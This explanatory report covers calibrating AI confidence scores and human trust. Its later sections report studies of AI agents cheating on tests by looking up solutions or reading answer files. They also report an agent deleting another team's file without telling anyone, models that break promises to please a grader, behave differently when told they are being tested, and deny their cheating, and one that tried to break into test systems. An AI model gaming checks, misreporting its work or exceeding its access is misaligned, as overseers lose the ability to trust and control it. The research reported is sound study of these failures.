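People who see outcomes may learn to make their own corrections. Li and Steyvers (March 2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's claim about which colour was more common and its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. They were then told whether they had judged correctly. The two colours were equally common, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

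The AI was right half the time in all four conditions. Its confidence scores were centred on 50% in one condition, too high in another, too low in a third, and reversed in the fourth, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
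| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people handled overconfident and underconfident scores as well as standard ones. Reversed scores were much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants who saw them were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Li and Steyvers model the learning as Platt scaling done in the head:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

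After each trial, the person changes b and w in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. At a displayed confidence of 50%, the log-odds are 0, so only b matters. In the overconfident condition, the fitted b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so people first treated a displayed 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and by the end as about 13%. People who saw reversed scores had to make w negative. Those who succeeded reached an average of −2.15, while the others ended near 0, which means they had stopped using the scores instead of reversing them.

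Conditions at work are usually less favourable. Feedback in the experiment was immediate and complete, whereas an employee may never find out that an approved reply was wrong. The scores were also unusually informative. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the cases correctly, and the scores had an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with 0.67 in the running example. With less informative scores, each outcome is weaker evidence of what a score means, so learning should take longer.

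This learning also causes a problem when a firm recalibrates its scores. Employees who have learned to read 0.95 as 0.85 may read the new, calibrated 0.85 as something lower. The firm should tell them when it installs a new calibration map and show them examples with known outcomes. Such learning could also undo an adjustment for perceived probability, because users who keep seeing 97% forecasts fail one time in ten may start to discount them.

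### Fitting the score to the user's own confidence

Employees usually have to combine the score with their own opinion. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even when the score is perfectly calibrated, sometimes no sensible rule combines the two well. A sensible rule here is one under which higher confidence, whether the AI's or the person's, never turns a yes into a no.

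Suppose an employee decides whether refund claims are genuine. The AI gives each claim a 0.4 or 0.6 probability of being genuine, and the employee is either doubtful or confident that it is. Each combination occurs 100 times, and the table shows how many of each 100 claims are genuine.

| AI's score | Employee doubtful | Employee confident | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
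| 0.6 | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the employee's confidence is informative too, since 55% of the claims the employee is confident in are genuine, compared with 45% of the others. But only 40% of the claims that look good to both are genuine, perhaps because skilled fraudsters make their claims convincing. The best policy rejects these claims and those that look bad to both, accepts the rest, and gets 300 of the 400 decisions right.

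No sensible rule matches this policy, which approves a claim when the AI's score is 0.4 and the employee is confident but rejects it when the score rises to 0.6. The best sensible rule rejects a claim only when the AI's score is low and the employee has doubts, and it gets 280 decisions right.

A condition called human alignment avoids this problem. It requires that the true probability never fall when the AI's confidence or the person's rises. One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the system would first ask for the employee's opinion, then display 0.1 or 0.8 to a doubtful employee and 0.7 or 0.4 to a confident one. Employees would then get the best result by approving every claim above 0.5.

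Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, using a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. The player then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change the guess.

Three groups of players had the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by secretly skewing which cards the players saw. Each AI score covered two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other, so their own confidence misled them about when to go above or below the AI's score. The second group saw a fair sample of cards,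 and the third saw a sample skewed to exaggerate the real difference between the piles. The largest drop in the chance of red as confidence rose was 0.20 in the least aligned group, 0.06 with fair samples and 0.10 with exaggerated ones.

When players first guessed the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the right choice. But the groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole gap.

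A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its players saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had corrected the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other players. The largest drop shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, and players made the better choice about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but correcting the scores has so far brought only a small benefit.

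Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to rely on the AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure learning by regret, the total value lost compared with using the best policy from the start. If a person has H levels of confidence, the AI has B levels and there are T decisions, the regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as

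√(H × B × T)

With four confidence levels for the person and ten for the AI, the learner has 40 combinations to work out. If the two are perfectly aligned, the learner needs only four cut-offs on the AI's score, one for each level of the person's confidence. The regret then grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI has.

The researchers tested this with algorithms, not people, that learned from records of the card game and four other tasks. Learners that assumed the chance of a positive outcome rises with the AI's score did better than one that treated every combination separately, even where alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting incomes from census data, where that chance did not rise steadily with the score. The theory also assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer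 would have repaid it.

### How the display changes self-confidence

Displaying an AI's confidence can change the user's own confidence, though everything above treats the two as separate. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 120 income predictions, 40 alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

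While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. After the AI was gone, their confidence remained closer to the AI's than it had been at the start, though the effect weakened. The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it gave advice, shared the decision or decided alone while the person watched. Feedback after every answer reduced the shift, and people who received it showed no significant lasting change.

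The participants' accuracy didn't change, so the shift affected their calibration. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any move towards the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Among people who received the AI's advice, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct answers. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI or with a less confident one, so some of the shift may have other causes, such as practice. If the shift is real, a score fitted to users' confidence before launch may fit less well after they have used the system for a while.

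### The case for deliberate overconfidence

If people underuse good advice, a firm could make the advice look more certain than it is. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. In place of an AI's advice, the study used the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

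They first recorded how people responded to the advice, and people changed their answers about half the time. They trained a model to predict these responses, then used it to choose the transformation of the scores that would make people's final answers most accurate. The transformation is a form of Platt scaling, fitted to people's behaviour instead of the AI's accuracy. It made the advice look much more confident.

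The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and showed each of them either the original or the inflated scores. On nearly all the tasks, the inflated scores improved accuracy and confidence in the correct answer more than the original scores did. In a repeat with British participants, inflation raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

Inflating the confidence shown makes people follow the AI's advice more often, so it helps when the advice is better than their own judgement and does harm when it is worse. For paintings, the advice was right 90.1% of the time and people alone 63.7%. If the AI's errors and people's errors were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements. For sarcasm, the figures were 78.1% and 72.7%, so the advice would be right in only 57% of disagreements. The gains were larger for paintings and cities,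 where the advice was more accurate.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. The dots experiment suggests that people who see outcomes would learn to discount it. The transformation was also the same for everyone, including people who already relied on the advice too much.

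Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues raise another objection in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, about confident advice that is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A simulated AI was right on ten of them and described its confidence as high, medium or low. When high confidence accompanied right answers and low confidence wrong ones, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When this was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People gave up correct answers more readily when wrong advice came with high confidence, and often rejected right advice that came with low confidence.

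Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful combinations "calibrated", but they are closer to perfect discrimination. A calibrated system that reports 80% confidence is still wrong one time in five, and this experiment would count those errors as miscalibrated. The study therefore shows how much harm a confident error can do, but it doesn't measure how much a firm would gain by calibrating its scores. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the effect.

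### Words, numbers and fluent prose

Firms can use words or numbers to show how confident an AI is. Words are quick to read and numbers are more precise, but people can disagree about what either means. Fregosi and colleagues chose words partly because earlier studies had classed 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. Neither their study nor the next experiment compared words directly with numbers, so this evidence doesn't show which works better.

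Verbal labels also hide differences that matter to a static policy. If the policy's threshold is 0.80 and "high" means anything above 0.70, the label covers answers on both sides of the threshold. Rounding has the same effect, since 0.76 and 0.84 both become "8 times out of 10". A firm that uses labels should set their boundaries where the recommended action changes, and state how often answers with each label have been right.

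A language model's reply also conveys confidence, whether or not the firm displays a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. The questions came from academic tests and trivia sets, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

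The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. Accuracy on these was 55% for GPT-3.5, 50% for PaLM 2 and 63% for GPT-4o. People who read the models' normal explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than these readers did. So the probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

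In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations in three lengths, with opening words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, though the answers were no more accurate. When the opening words matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

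An employee may judge a draft by its tone as well as by the calibrated score beside it, and the two can conflict. For example, a draft with a score of 0.55 might begin "Your parcel will definitely arrive on Tuesday". The firm can have the model write a short explanation that matches the rescaled score and states any doubt in the first sentence.

### Choosing a display

The firm should first check whether employees can improve on the drafts. If they do no better than the system on low-scoring drafts, showing them the scores won't help much, and the firm would do better to give them the order record or send those messages to a specialist.

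Where employees do have something to add, the evidence supports showing them a plain frequency from the calibrated scores, such as "similar answers are right about 7 times in 10", together with the recommended action. The firm should not inflate the number. For important decisions, it can ask for the employee's view before showing the score. This lets the firm measure human alignment, although none of these experiments tested whether asking first improves decisions. Employees also need to learn which of their approvals were wrong, because feedback helps them interpret the scores and limits the drift in their own confidence.

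The firm should then compare displays by the accuracy of the replies that customers receive, not by how much employees say they trust the system. It needs about 900 decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85%. It needs more if each employee makes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

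## What a confidence score leaves out

Suppose the firm's scores are now perfectly calibrated for every kind of message, and its employees read them correctly. An answer scored 0.85 then has an 85% chance of being correct, but only by the definition of "correct" that the firm gave the people who labelled its test answers.

### What counts as correct

If the labellers checked only the facts, a reply that gives the right delivery date counts as correct even if it also gives out another customer's address. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, discuss a more serious case, a neural network that researchers built to pick out criminals from facial features in photos, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They argue that a judge still could not trust its output, because sentencing people for the shape of their nose violates due process and fairness. Calibrating the network's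 scores would not remove that objection.

An AI agent can also reach the right result by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited the record of each run. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. They solved only 26.1% without cheating. A score that perfectly predicted passes would therefore average 0.415, and reading it as the chance of a genuine solution would overstate that chance by about 15 percentage points. When the prompt forbade cheating in the strictest wording tested, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

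Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A test that measured only free space would count this as a success.

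An accuracy-based score does not measure this property, and one measure of misbehaviour cannot replace the others. Gray Swan tests separately for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulating them). Gemini 4 Hydrogen's results were 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

How an agent behaves when working alone may also be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

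The firm can fix part of the problem by changing what it labels as correct. It can label a draft correct only if the draft is accurate and reveals nothing private, and label an agent's task correct only if the log shows no cheating. It then refits the calibration map to the new labels. This makes labelling slower, and the new labels cover only the faults someone thought to look for.

### When the model states its own confidence

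A further problem with verbalized confidence is that training shapes a stated "90%" like any other text the model produces. Developers can reward well-calibrated statements directly, as the section on choosing a score explained. The model may then learn to report its chance of being right, or whatever number is likely to earn the most reward.

In July 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate two motives of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow what their developers want or what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores outputs during training. Usually it rewards what the developers want, so both kinds of model behave identically. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with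 a different set for each copy. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to finish. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run.

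| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding tests that involved only style, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also followed the grader's preference more as training went on, though the increase varied between tests. The training run included no safety training, so released models may behave differently.

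Højmark and colleagues did not test calibration, so applying their results to it is an inference. If a grader uses a proper scoring rule, a model that honestly reports its chance of being right and a model that reports the best-rewarded number will give the same number on every graded question. A calibration test cannot tell them apart. The researchers argue that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers intended. Its stated confidence could then drift, perhaps towards high numbers that please users. It might also stay calibrated out of habit, or because the model assumes that any conversation might be graded.

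Tentative evidence suggests that one recent model behaves differently when told it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days, covered a single environment, and measured cheating rather than confidence.

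Asking a model whether it did the work properly is no substitute for checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time. When researchers asked about these attempts afterwards, the models did not consistently admit them, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

To guard against this, the firm can calibrate on ordinary customer messages and have employees label the answers later, instead of giving the model a separate quiz. If the model can't tell which answers will be labelled, it can't treat those messages differently. The random checks in the monitoring routine have the same advantage. Scores based on repeated answers or a probe don't rely on the model's stated confidence, but training still shapes the behaviour they measure.

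### Rare and severe failures

A calibrated score gives the chance of an error but not its cost. With the costs used earlier, 100 for a wrong answer and 20 for a check, the threshold was 0.80, and the firm sent the 400 answers scored 0.85 unchecked. Sixty of them were wrong. Suppose 59 of those errors do cost 100 each, but the last tells a customer to ignore a safety recall and costs 20,000. The average cost of an error is then

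(59 × 100 + 20,000)/60 ≈ 432

and the threshold rises to 1 − 20/432, or about 0.95. The firm should have checked all 400 answers, although the scores were perfectly calibrated.

The firm might never learn this from its test. If one error in 60 is this severe in the long run, a sample of 60 errors has a 36% chance of containing no severe ones. Detecting rarer failures takes far more data. The next table assumes a severe failure in one answer out of 10,000.

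| Labelled answers | Severe failures expected | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 150,000 | 15 | Almost 0 |

Even 30,000 labelled answers would probably reveal only a few such failures, and it would take about 150,000 to estimate their rate to within 50%. Yet at that rate, a firm that sends a million unchecked answers a year would cause about 100 severe failures.

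Very high confidence scores are hard to test because errors should be so rare. If a system gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.9999 and that score is accurate, there will most likely be no errors among them. But if the true accuracy were 0.999, which means ten times as many errors, there would still be none 37% of the time.

User reports suggest that some AI failures do much more harm than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, so these shares do not show how often severe failures occur in ordinary use. But if the four levels were given harm weights of 1, 10, 100 and 10,000,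 the 121 severe incidents would account for 94% of the total harm.

Failures can also become more harmful without becoming more frequent. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one of its tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's test systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

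Since random samples rarely include such cases, testers have to search for them. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, and these have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Searching this way shows what can go wrong but not how often it will happen with ordinary customers. For the worst outcomes, the firm can use a rule instead of a score threshold, such as sending every message that mentions a recall to an employee.

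### Reliance, good will and contracts

Philosophers disagree about whether even complete evidence of performance could justify trust in a machine. Durán and Pozzi's survey describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and much of the disagreement is about what that factor is.

On the rational-choice account, people trust a system when they calculate that it will probably perform as expected, whatever its motives. In one version that Durán and Pozzi describe, trusting an AI system means relying on it without monitoring it or updating one's beliefs, which is very close to a static trust model. U-trustworthiness, from the section on thresholds, likewise treats trustworthiness as competence. Calibration contributes a great deal on the rational-choice account because it supplies the probability used in that calculation.

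Critics reply that the rational-choice account describes only reliance, and can't explain why a patient whose doctor deceives them feels betrayed while a driver whose car won't start is merely disappointed. Durán and Pozzi raise another difficulty for theories based on reliability. Suppose a generally reliable medical system classifies one cancer patient as healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but it isn't clear that doctors are entitled to go on relying on it as before. They could learn from a calibrated score to expect some misses, but not whether those misses are acceptable.

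A second group of philosophers holds that trust also requires good will or a moral commitment. Mark Ryan took this position in a 2020 paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *In AI We Trust*. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but he isn't trustworthy. AI systems have no feelings and can't bear moral responsibility, so in Ryan's view people can rely on them but can't properly trust them. Responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them. On this view, good calibration is a reason to rely on a machine but doesn't make it any more trustworthy. A company that publishes an unflattering reliability diagram may still give customers some reason to trust the company itself.

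Good will would not solve the firm's practical problem, because a kind and honest employee can still quote the wrong delivery date. But the sexist employer resembles Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking models. Both behave well while sanctions or rewards are in place, and a record of good behaviour doesn't show how they will behave once those incentives are gone. So even a firm that cares only about reliability has a reason to ask why a system performs well.

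In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues offer a third account, in which trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep a particular contract, or specified expectation about its behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) explains that such trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes the trust. If an employee trusts the drafts because the interface looks professional, that trust is unwarranted even if the drafts are good.

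Correctness is one possible contract. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only 50% of the time but makes its mistakes on recognisable kinds of case, so people who can recognise those cases know when to believe it. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall accuracy than on whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and they mention calibrated probabilities as one way to achieve this. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones.

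Calibration fits this account better than the other two. *Trust in AI* (2022) proposes a "contractual trustworthiness score", the estimated likelihood that a model will keep a given contract. A calibrated confidence score is this estimate for the contract "this answer is correct". But there are many other contracts, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest drawing them from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines have seven main requirements, including privacy, fairness and accountability, and accuracy is one of five factors listed under a single requirement.

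Static models also have trouble meeting the requirement that trustworthiness cause the trust. The firm based its threshold on how the system performed when it was tested, but nothing ties that threshold to how the system behaves later.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) builds on the contract account but concedes that the account may be over-simplified and misses much of what trust involves in human societies. A contract can also omit something a firm expects, and the firm may notice only after a failure.

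### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model covers four dimensions besides performance, whose scale is described in the section on success rates. Steinmetz and colleagues rate each dimension from 1 to 4 for a particular system and task, and a system must meet every requirement of a level to reach it. Their two worked examples are ChatGPT, running the now old GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science, and PhaseNet, a model that detects earthquake waves, applied to Italian data.

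| Dimension | Main requirements for level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | Systematic tests on the intended task, with a measure of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | Systematic measurement of several kinds of each, with guidance on when to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have a roughly accurate idea of how the system works | 1 | 2 |
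| Safety and security | Tested safeguards, and only trusted parties see inputs and outputs | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Established usability tests and thorough training | 3 | 1 |

Confidence belongs under performance characterization. PhaseNet reached level 3 there because its developers had tested it on the intended data and estimated the uncertainty, finding, for example, that it detects 80% of the waves, give or take 5 percentage points. ChatGPT stayed at level 2 because its tests covered general science and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. Systematic tests on nuclear questions and a calibrated confidence score could raise it to level 3, but its other four ratings would stay the same. Checking calibration in different subgroups would count towards bias and robustness.

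An expert who knows the system has to supply the ratings, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. The ratings apply to a system and a task as a whole, so they can help a firm decide which system to buy or where to improve it, but not which of today's drafts to check.

### In defence of the proxy

A confidence score can help with that last decision because it applies to one output, whereas Gray Swan's cheating rates and the maturity ratings are the same for every answer from a system. A confidence score can also take very little compute to obtain.

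Above all, anyone who has a model's confidence scores and the outcomes can check whether the scores are wrong. By counting errors, the firm's employees found that its raw scores were. There is no similar count for good will. Explanations of a model's inner workings are also harder to test. Durán and Pozzi note that a tool that explains an algorithm may itself be biased or incomplete, so people need grounds for trusting the tool, and using a second tool to check the first would raise the same question.

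The firm can use the same method to fit and test scores for other properties if employees can label examples of them, such as drafts for privacy or agents' logs for cheating. The practical limit is the number of labels needed. If labelling an answer costs as much as checking one, a test with 1,000 answers costs 20,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 answers, the firm would have to label about 30,000 answers, which would cost 600,000.
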